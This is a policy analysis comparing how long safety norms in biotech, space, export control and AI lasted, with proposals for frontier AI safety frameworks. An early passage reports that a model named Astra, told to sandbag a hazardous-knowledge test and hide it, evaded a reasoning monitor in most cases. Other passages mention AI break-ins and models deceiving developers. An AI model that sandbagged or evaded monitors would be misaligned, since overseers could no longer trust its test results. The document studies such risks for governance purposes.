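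A limit on training compute gives more warning than a capability threshold. A company knows roughly how many operations a large training run will use before starting it, so it has time to prepare. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical from a few days of tests on a model it had already built, far short of the six months in its 2023 example. Outsiders can also estimate training compute, as Epoch AI does, but they cannot check a model's cyber abilities unless the company gives them access.

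A company can also misjudge a model before any test takes place. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A model could affect a test's result by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Astra's high scores make it unlikely that it held back on the cyber tests, but a later model might sandbag to stay below a threshold based on test results, which it could not do if the threshold were based on the number of operations used to train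 it.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to retest a model whenever its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled, and then judge the results. The 2025 framework ties testing mainly to planned releases and to OpenAI's own view of which systems are significantly more capable. A fixed rule about when to test would have given OpenAI less freedom to choose when to test Astra, though it would not have settled whether the model was Critical.

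## Which design features kept norms relevant

OpenAI's capability threshold led it to put stricter controls on Astra, but several norms without one have lasted far longer than OpenAI's framework. Across the cases, norms held best when parties had more to lose by breaking them than by keeping them. Design features helped when they gave parties more reason to comply, or when they let someone correct outdated wording without every party's consent.

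### The cases side by side

Times in the table are years from adoption, as of December 2026. A dash means "not yet" or no known case. Funding conditions count as binding rules. A country in brackets means the rule applies only there. The last column lists each norm's features: a review clause or planned end date (review), a trigger tied to capabilities (trigger), a standing body (body), regular observation by outsiders (monitoring), and a threat to funding, licences or trade (sanction).

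| Norm | Adopted | First serious breach | Obsolescence | Formal weakening | Binding rule | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar rules | July 1974 | – | – | – | 1.9 (US) | Review |
| NIH Guidelines | June 1976 | 4 | – | 2.5 | From the start | Body, monitoring, sanction |
| 14-day embryo limit | 1979 | – | – | 42 | 11 (Britain) | Review, body |
| US–Japan computer limit | June 1991 | – | 1.7 | 2.7 | – | Sanction |
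| 25-year limit on dead satellites | Oct 2002 | Undated | 16 | – | 20 (US) | Body, monitoring |
| Space agencies' clause against destroying satellites | Oct 2002 | 4.3 | – | – | – | Body, monitoring |
| UN clause against destroying satellites | Dec 2007 | 13.9 | – | – | – | Body, monitoring |
| DNA synthesis companies' protocol | Nov 2009 | – | – | – | 17 (US) | Review (from 2017), body |
| US guidance on DNA screening | Oct 2010 | – | 10 | – | 16 (US) | None |
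| Bird flu research pause | Jan 2012 | – | – | – | 1 (US) | Review |
| Export control on intrusion software | Dec 2013 | – | – | 4 | – | Review, body, sanction |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure | June 2015 | 0.5 | – | – | – | Body (from 2026) |
| US–China pledge on commercial theft | Sept 2015 | 0.3–3.2 | – | – | – | Monitoring, sanction |
| Restraint on heritable editing | Dec 2015 | 2.5 | – | – | 5 (China) | Review |
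| Google's ban on AI for weapons | June 2018 | – | – | 6.7 | – | None |
| ISSCR's test for embryo models | May 2021 | – | 2 | – | – | Review, body |
| US pledge on anti-satellite tests | April 2022 | – | – | – | – | Monitoring |
| OpenAI's ban on military uses | March 2023 | – | – | 0.8 | – | None |
| White House AI commitments | July 2023 | – | – | – | – | Trigger |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Sept 2023 | – | – | 1.1 | – | Trigger, monitoring (from 2025) |
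| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dec 2023 | – | – | 1.3 | – | Trigger, review (from 2025) |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | – | – | 0.7 | – | Trigger |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 0.7 | – | – | – | Trigger |
| Call against mirror bacteria | Dec 2024 | – | – | – | 1.6 (US) | None |
| Joint Commitment on frontier AI | Sept 2026 | – | – | – | – | Monitoring (planned) |

A few entries depend on judgement. Martin Cline's unapproved treatment of two patients in 1980 counts here as the first serious breach of the NIH Guidelines, although most researchers continued to match containment to risk. Some operators miss the 25-year satellite limit every year, so there is no single date for its first serious breach. For the two export controls, the norm is the agreement between governments. No binding rule has replaced that agreement, but the sanctions fall on companies. The White House's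 framework for early access to AI models is left out because its text is secret.

The research pauses of 1974 and 2012 ended as their organisers intended, so their ending does not count as weakening. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, criticised Nyarko's survival analysis for ignoring the distinction between a planned ending and weakening. Governments often give an agreement a fixed term and then replace it with another. Coffee exporters and importers did so from 1962, and their cooperation lasted much longer than any single agreement. Latin American producers wanted to lock in their share of exports, while African producers expected theirs to grow. Both accepted a short agreement because they could renegotiate the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

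Twenty-two of the 25 norms have reached at least one end point. If the other three count as lasting at least their present age, half of the 25 reached their first end point within about two to two and a half years. This is a range because the date China first broke its pledge is uncertain.

Seven norms had a serious breach that can be dated, after a median of 2.5 to 3.2 years. Nine were formally weakened, after a median of 2.5 years. Binding rules at least partly replaced eight norms, after a median of eight years, or five years if the two norms on DNA screening count as one. Four became obsolete after 1.7 to 16 years, but the cases are too few and the times too varied for a useful median.

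These medians are too short because they leave out norms that have not reached the end point. When survival analysis includes those norms, the median time to a serious breach rises to about 14 years. But only four norms remain in the calculation by that age, so the figure depends almost entirely on the date of one Russian missile test.

### Funding and market sanctions

A promise can be soft in three separate ways: it may create no firm duty, use vague wording, or leave nobody in charge of interpreting it. Soft promises are easier to agree on and leave room to learn, and drafters can harden one aspect at a time. In 1976, for example, NIH made the duty firmer by requiring grant recipients to follow its rules on recombinant DNA.

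The NIH Guidelines are the best evidence that sanctions help keep norms relevant, since their central requirement has lasted fifty years. The US–China pledge, the clearest sign that a cyber norm changed a government's behaviour, also followed a threat of American sanctions. A party that expects to lose money by breaking a norm has less to gain from breaking it. Research on treaties similarly finds that enforcement is the only adjustable design choice that seems able to make treaties on subjects such as human rights and the environment more effective.

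The 1991 export limit on computers suggests that sanctions alone don't keep a norm relevant. Exporters faced legal penalties, but ordinary workstations passed the limit within twenty months. Penalties can make people obey a rule without keeping its thresholds current. Buyers can also punish companies for restraint, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use.

Few voluntary AI norms have had much enforcement. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Gutierrez and Marchant at Brookings, describes a database of 634 AI programmes from 2001 to 2019 that set expectations governments cannot directly enforce. About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned an enforcement or implementation mechanism. These mechanisms include internal committees and performance indicators, so the share with a penalty was probably much smaller.

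Treaties have penalties more often than voluntary norms do. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* reports formal punishment provisions in almost half of a random sample of economic and human rights agreements, and in a much smaller share of environmental and security agreements.

### Outside monitoring

Just over half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample provide for monitoring. Monitoring can help even when an agreement has no formal punishment, because a party that sees another cheating can respond in kind. The American pledge on anti-satellite tests fits this account, since several governments and companies track debris and would notice a violation. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can also find weaknesses that are not apparent from a company's public report.

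Monitoring restrains a party only if it cares who finds out or if someone is willing to act on the information. China must have expected space agencies to track the debris from its 2007 anti-satellite test, which left thousands of trackable fragments, but it destroyed the satellite anyway. Many of the heaviest satellites also miss the 25-year limit for leaving orbit, although ESA tracks them.

Monitors also need the freedom to report what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. None promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis, but it can still remove confidential evidence.

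### Standing bodies and how they decide

NIH's advisory committee kept the rules on recombinant DNA usable by revising them repeatedly. ISSCR replaced its test for embryo models about two years after new experiments made it outdated. Both bodies could act even when some members objected. Keeping norms current depends on this power, because nearly every revision leaves somebody worse off.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is also a standing body, but any of its 42 members can block a change. Its computer limits lagged behind American ones, and Russia has since vetoed several additions to its list. The space agencies' debris committee also works by consensus and has revised its guidelines four times without changing the 25-year figure. These two cases suggest that a standing body's voting rule matters more for keeping norms relevant than whether the body exists.

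It also helps to separate the people who gather evidence from those who decide what to do about it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found this separation in all five of the American programmes it judged most successful at learning from experience. One is air safety. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the department that regulates airlines. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

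### Review clauses and end dates

A fixed review date forces someone to look at the rule and gives researchers and funders a reason to produce evidence in time. Few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed. Companies in the DNA synthesis consortium must update their shared pathogen database every year. The US health department promised regular reviews of its screening guidance but set no date, and took thirteen years to revise it.

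Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) uses a formal model to examine when a time limit is worthwhile. The less certain governments are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more they benefit from a short agreement that they can renegotiate. Noise, meaning changes in results that the agreement did not cause, reduces this benefit because it makes experience harder to interpret. A review of the US–China pledge would have had this problem, since FireEye's data could not separate the pledge's effect from other pressures on China.

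The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab shows the risk of scheduling reviews of a norm. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) lifted its prohibition on exceeding the limit at a review in 2021, partly because the next review was not due for about five years. People who wanted a longer limit could press for it at the 2021 review, and the wait for the next one gave them a reason not to delay.

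Promised reviews may also never happen. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for re-examining existing rules, and only the five successful programmes had both committed to review in advance and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence. In six other cases, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. Officials sometimes changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules.

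The air pollution programme was the most developed of the five. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but they still changed policy in both directions. The agency first regulated the total amount of particles in the air, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as evidence accumulated that smaller particles did more harm. It replaced an outdated measure, whereas the governments that controlled computer exports mostly kept the same measure and raised the threshold. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a report on a 2016 conference, took the same approach to driverless cars and synthetic biology.

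### Capability triggers and wording

Capability triggers, which require safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability, worked at least twice. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, both on uncertain evidence. A trigger lets a company accept a duty before it knows which model the duty will burden, when the promise requires little sacrifice.

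The same delay creates the main weakness, because the company has the most reason to rewrite the rule just before the trigger applies. Anthropic removed its lower threshold for automated research two weeks after saying that threshold was getting harder to rule out. All three company frameworks in the table had triggers, and each company loosened its framework within 16 months of adopting it.

Companies can also make a trigger vaguer without removing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' frameworks and found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate. It changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

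A norm's wording explains whether it became obsolete better than any of the five features does. The four norms that became obsolete all described the technology of their day: a computer's speed, a length of DNA, a lifetime suited to satellites launched singly or in small groups, and the cell types in an embryo model. No norm that prohibits a harmful result, such as damage to infrastructure, became obsolete. Although the 14-day limit is a fixed number, it still identifies the activity it was meant to restrict because it is based on how far an embryo has developed rather than on a laboratory's equipment.

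### Telling an update from a weakening

Every loosening counts as formal weakening in the table, but some preserved the norm's purpose and others mainly removed its cost. To tell them apart, take an act that the old wording would have stopped and the new wording allows. The revision is an update if there is evidence, open to outsiders, for at least one of these claims:

- The act is less dangerous than the drafters believed.
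- The act was never part of the danger they had in mind.
- Stopping the act no longer prevents the harm.

If the main new fact is that stopping the act has become more expensive, the revision is a weakening.

| Revision | What it newly allowed | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH exempts work with *E. coli* K-12, 1981 | Most K-12 experiments, free of the Guidelines | Infection specialists and mouse experiments indicated less danger | Update |
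| Wassenaar narrows its control on intrusion software, 2017 | Sharing details of software flaws abroad | The drafters were aiming at spyware, not defensive research | Update |
| US raises its computer limit to 28,000 Mtops, 2000 | Faster exports to countries such as China | Clusters built from unrestricted parts were already faster | Mostly an update |
| ISSCR lifts the 14-day prohibition, 2021 | Longer culture, after review | Research past day 14 had become feasible and useful | Weakening |
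| Google drops its weapons ban, 2025 | AI for weapons | Demand and competition had grown | Weakening |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Work on a model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic expected that pausing alone would not help | Weakening |

Raising the computer limit was only "mostly" an update because American officials had not examined which military uses the increase would permit. Anthropic's revision is the closest call. Its argument that a lone pause would achieve little is a claim of the third kind, but the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If careless competitors later made a pause plainly useless, the same revision would pass the test.

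Weakening a norm can still be justified, as the change to the 14-day limit may have been. The test shows only that the people revising the norm are making a new bargain and need to defend it as one.

To apply the test, outsiders first have to find what changed, and companies often make this difficult. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's August 2025 framework replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They noted that when a company doesn't explain its changes, observers struggle to tell whether it has adapted its commitments or weakened them.

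Zhu's study is the most systematic attempt to measure such changes. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

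In their own accounts of their revisions, companies did not fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Staff may be keener to describe what they have added, so the gap does not prove that the companies meant to hide the weakenings. Since January 2026, California has required a published justification for material changes. Unidentified changes were no less common in the five revisions after that date than in the three before it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

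Zhu counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the share to 70%. Language models did much of the first coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also did not ask whether each weakening had a good reason, so some would count as updates under the test above.

### Rival explanations

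What parties could gain by breaking a norm explains these cases at least as well as any design feature does. States now gain little from destructive anti-satellite tests, and no one is known to be pursuing mirror bacteria. Google and OpenAI dropped their military bans as defence work became more lucrative. But potential gain does not explain every case, since biologists badly wanted to do the experiments they postponed in 1974.

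Small groups may keep promises more easily, because members know one another and can put pressure on a defector. That fits the research pauses of 1974 and 2012. But the US–China pledge had only two parties and lasted at most a little over three years, while the UN's clause against destroying satellites addressed every spacefaring state and held for almost fourteen years. A promise with a single author may be the least stable, since nobody else has to agree to a change. Companies revising their own texts accounted for five of the nine formal weakenings, and four of those changes came within 16 months of adoption.

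Making breaches easy to detect has a mixed record too. Russia and China could deny their cyber operations, and He Jiankui kept most of his work secret, so the chance of concealment probably made those breaches more tempting. But both countries also destroyed satellites, even though other countries' tracking systems could detect it.

Parties' expectations about their future power may shape a norm before anyone signs it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. A company that expects to lead its industry may have the same reason to prefer promises it can easily change. If so, easy exit would be a sign of weak commitment as well as a cause of early failure.

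Drafters choose design features to suit the problem they face, so simple comparisons are misleading. In Koremenos's theory, governments add sanctions when the temptation to cheat is strong and fixed terms when the future is uncertain. Norms with sanctions may therefore be harder to uphold from the start, and comparing them with norms that lack sanctions could make sanctions look less useful than they are.

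Design features also tend to occur together. NIH had money, a standing body and a small field of researchers who were used to its committees, so nobody can say how the Guidelines would have fared with only one of these. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has a similar problem in its comparison of six ways of governing AI. The most capable systems were subject to voluntary commitments, which also had the weakest design, so the comparison could not separate the effect of weak design from the effect of advanced technology.

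The 25 cases are in the table because people wrote about them, so the table favours famous successes and public failures over norms that quietly lapsed. It includes only one AI norm from before 2020, Google's weapons ban, although Gutierrez and Marchant's database has 634 programmes from that period.

Comparisons within one technology are more reliable than the medians, because the pace of technical change is the same for both norms. The companies that screened DNA orders made the first revision to their protocol in 2017, six years before the US health department revised its guidance. The FCC cut the time limit for removing dead satellites from orbit to five years, while the space agencies' committee kept its limit at 25. In both pairs, the body that revised faster could act without every government's consent and worked with the technology daily.

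## What the record implies for frontier AI safety commitments

AI companies can revise their safety frameworks quickly because they work with the technology daily and need nobody else's consent. That also means they can weaken the frameworks on their own, so drafters need to make weakening a framework difficult while keeping it easy to update.

### What current frameworks provide

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. All twelve cover updates and accountability in some form. Nine set out when the company will test its models, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include a promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't do this.

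| Company | Review of the framework | When it tests models | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least yearly | Before releasing any frontier model, and for large advances in internal agents | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Microsoft | Every six months | During and after initial training, before release, and at least every six months | Executive officers |
| Amazon | At least yearly | During training, before release and before major updates | Senior leadership |
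| Meta | No date | On an early version, with more tests if it does well | A leadership team |
| Naver | No date | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Board or its risk committee |
| Cohere | No date | No schedule | Chief scientist |

All six companies keep the final decision in-house. Other companies have added some checks on revision. G42, an Emirati company, promises to have a yearly external review and to set a new, higher threshold whenever a model reaches an existing one. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, needs its board's approval and outside advice to raise its thresholds.

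### Reviews by date or by event

Outsiders can easily tell when a company has missed a fixed review date, but that date may fall months after a dangerous model appears. A review triggered by an event, such as a new release or a break-in, happens when there is something to discuss, although someone has to admit that the event has happened. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached its highest threshold, but it did not do so.

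The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two. Companies can sign the code to help show they comply with the AI Act. In the passages METR quotes, signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate or that they are not following it.

How often a company needs to review depends on how fast its models improve. Suppose it releases a major model every four months, and the capability it is watching doubles every six. Its framework describes safeguards for models up to a certain threshold and nothing beyond. The framework stays useful as long as the company reviews it before a model passes that threshold. Rearranging the formula for the life of a computer limit gives

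*k* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *k* is the threshold as a multiple of today's best model, *t* the time until the next review and *d* the doubling time.

With a yearly review, *k* is 2^(12/6), or 4, so the threshold must be four times today's level. The next three models will reach about 1.6, 2.5 and 4 times today's level. If the company set the threshold at only twice today's level, the second model would pass it, and the company would have no written safeguards for that model until the review four months later. If a review follows each release, *k* falls to 2^(4/6), or about 1.6.

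These figures leave no time to build the safeguards. If that takes six months, the company has to add six months to *t*.

| What the threshold must allow for | Yearly review | Review after each release |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the next review | 4 times today's level | 1.6 times |
| The same, plus six months to build safeguards | 8 times | 3.2 times |
| The same, if capability doubles every four months | 23 times | 5.7 times |

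Frequent reviews matter more when progress speeds up. They also let a company write rules for models only slightly better than the ones it has, which is easier than planning further ahead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead because it found this "overly rigid".

Reviewing a rule three times a year gives its opponents three chances to loosen it. A company could also avoid reviews by keeping its best models for internal use. After a year without a release, those models could be four times as capable as its last public one, far beyond the review threshold of 1.6 times. It would be better to require a review at each release or every four months, whichever comes first, and to count internal models.

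The same arithmetic shows that some provisions are weak. At this pace a sixfold gain takes more than 15 months, so Naver's three-month schedule would come first unless a model improved suddenly. The EU code requires each company to define at least one risk level that its model has not reached, but that level can be very close to the model's current one. The model would reach a level 20% higher in about seven weeks.

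The formula assumes steady progress and a measure with no ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. It does not work for a test where models already score close to 100%.

### Compute, test results or incidents

A compute threshold gives early warning but misses efficient models such as DeepSeek's.

Test results measure danger more directly, but a precise number can be a poor standard. xAI's framework allowed a release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet that requirement.

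Companies find it hard to dispute an incident, and the break-ins of summer 2026 led both OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some training. But a safeguard that starts only after an incident can't protect the people harmed in the first one.

Each kind of trigger suits a different purpose. Compute or a light automated test can determine when a company must run detailed tests, and those tests can determine which safeguards it needs. An incident can then be a reason to reconsider those safeguards, even if the tests found no problem. The EU code comes close to this. Signatories run light tests at points they set by time, compute or stage of development, take serious incidents into account, and carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

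### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The company's own staff know the model best and can act the same day, but they have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. A board is somewhat more detached but depends on what staff tell it. Outside evaluators can find problems that insiders miss. In early 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But few organisations can do this work, and they often have little time with a model before its release.

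A government body would have more authority, but it would need technical staff. If its officials worked in secret, as officials do under the White House's early-access framework, the public could not check their decisions either.

The air safety approach suggests a compromise in which an outside evaluator decides whether an AI model has crossed the threshold and the company decides how to meet the resulting duty. The company could still argue that its safeguards were good enough, but it could no longer avoid the duty by interpreting an unclear test in its own favour.

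If companies won't accept that, they can at least commit to treating an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Under G42's framework, by contrast, a model counts as safe if it scores lower on public tests than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold. This saves a small developer a lot of work, but it fails if the lower-scoring model is better at the dangerous task.

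### Notice and reasons before a weakening

Under the policy that METR reviewed, Anthropic had to publish each new version before it took effect and log the changes. Outsiders can see what changed but, unlike under NIH's 30-day notice for its recombinant DNA rules, they get no time to object. However, a notice period would do harm if a company found that a rule was impossible to follow or made its models less safe, and had to wait to change it.

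A company could reduce that drawback by tightening rules immediately and giving notice only before loosening them. It could also promise not to apply looser rules to a model already in testing. Under that promise, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. For the company in the example, four months' notice would ensure that at least one more model came out under the old rule.

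When a company changes a commitment, its published reasons should include evidence that the change is an update rather than a weakening, for instance evidence that the activity is less dangerous than the drafters believed. If the real reason is cost, the company should say so.

### When a rival does not comply

An unconditional promise is the clearest option and does not require the company to judge its rivals' safeguards. However, keeping it also puts the company at the greatest disadvantage if those rivals carry on.

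An exit clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones, may prevent the company from abandoning its safety commitment altogether. But Williams and Freund point out that such a clause gives a company a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. A matching clause, like the one Anthropic adopted in 2026, commits a company to strengthen its safeguards when a rival does. It can improve standards across the industry, but it has no effect if every company waits for another to strengthen its safeguards first.

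Companies could also make a strict promise that takes effect only once a set number of rivals have made it, just as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. No company would then be at a disadvantage for committing first. However, a few holdouts could stop the promise from taking effect, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree to.

A company that insists on an exit clause can limit the damage by keeping a minimum set of safeguards whatever its rivals do. The clause could require the company to name the danger that a rival's model already poses, publish its evidence and get its board's approval before using the exemption. The exemption could expire at the next release unless the board renewed it. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem of careless rivals, it should campaign harder for regulation.

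### Promises that the law now enforces

California, New York and the EU have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a framework | Yearly review; new text and reasons within 30 days of a material change | The same | Yearly assessment or sooner; a log of how and why the text changed; full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
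| Updating definitions | State technology department recommends changes to three definitions every year, first by 1 January 2027 | Enforcement office recommends any changes to the law every year from 2028 | European Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
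| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them in August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, whereas breaking such a promise previously carried no legal penalty.

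The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes the same duty. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the companies, that can write further rules. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states expect companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it.

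Neither state's law stops a company from weakening its framework. A company can drop a promise and wait up to 30 days to explain why, and neither law sets a standard for the explanation. Because the laws penalize broken promises, companies also have a reason to write that they "may" do something instead of that they "will".

A company can also put its legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Williams and Freund, and OpenAI has a similar document. The duty to comply may then not cover promises made only in the voluntary policy. But both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that publicly claimed to follow a voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could still face a penalty, unless it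 had made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

The American fines are small. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1 million in California and $300 million in Europe. Legislators in California and New York reduced their fines late in the process. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York had planned fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

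The EU code is voluntary, and the fines come from the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but is still subject to the Act. Signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promise to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. On paper, this comes close to the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its policy. However, each company decides which risks are acceptable, and has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

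Federal law could override the state rules. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, traces attempts to do this from President Trump's call for a single federal standard in November 2025 to the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, in June 2026. The draft, which Congress has not passed, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

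### Do strict promises fail when they bind?

Companies tend to abandon strict promises when keeping them becomes difficult. Anthropic's pause commitment and Google's weapons ban both support this objection to making them. One response, which Williams and Freund favour, is for companies to promise only what they will certainly do.

A strict promise can be useful even before it is triggered. Anthropic worked hard on its ASL-3 safeguards while its policy still required a pause if they were late, and the safeguards were ready when the company needed them. It might have built them anyway, but a deadline with a penalty usually helps.

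The larger problem is a promise that leaves a company only one response, which would badly hurt its business. The Anthropic policy that METR reviewed had intermediate steps. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete the weights. A framework could add more steps between these, such as releasing a model only to vetted users or delaying the next training run, because a company is more likely to take a step that does its business less harm.

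### Do triggers reward not looking?

If a test showing that a model is dangerous leads to expensive duties, a company can save money by testing late, badly or not at all. This is a practical concern because METR found that five of twelve frameworks do not promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

Drafters can remove much of the reward for delaying tests by attaching consequences to the delay too. Magic's policy requires the company to have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models score above 50% on a public coding test. If those tests aren't ready, the company must halt further development until they are. A company with such a rule gains nothing by putting off the tests, though it could still design easy ones. The EU code addresses that by requiring state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities and reduce the chance that it deceives its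 testers.

Employees are another safeguard because they know which tests the company skipped. California protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a legal violation. Late amendments removed this protection from contractors.

### Does law fix weak standards in place?

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. California is making companies disclose more now so that legislators have better evidence for later rules. AEI also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

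The first year gave the objection some support. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI break-in, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called this a mistake. The law generally counts an incident only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

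California's yearly review may not fix this. The technology department has to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of an incident, and the legislature can ignore its advice. California's compromises have already spread to New York, which copied its definition of an incident and lowered fines towards its level. But New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the law and add reporting requirements by itself, which should make mistakes in New York's law easier to correct.

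A weak law can also make a stronger one easier to pass, because officials learn the subject and build a record of what went wrong. In early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If it passes, California will have moved from disclosure rules to limits on development within about two years of SB 53 taking effect.
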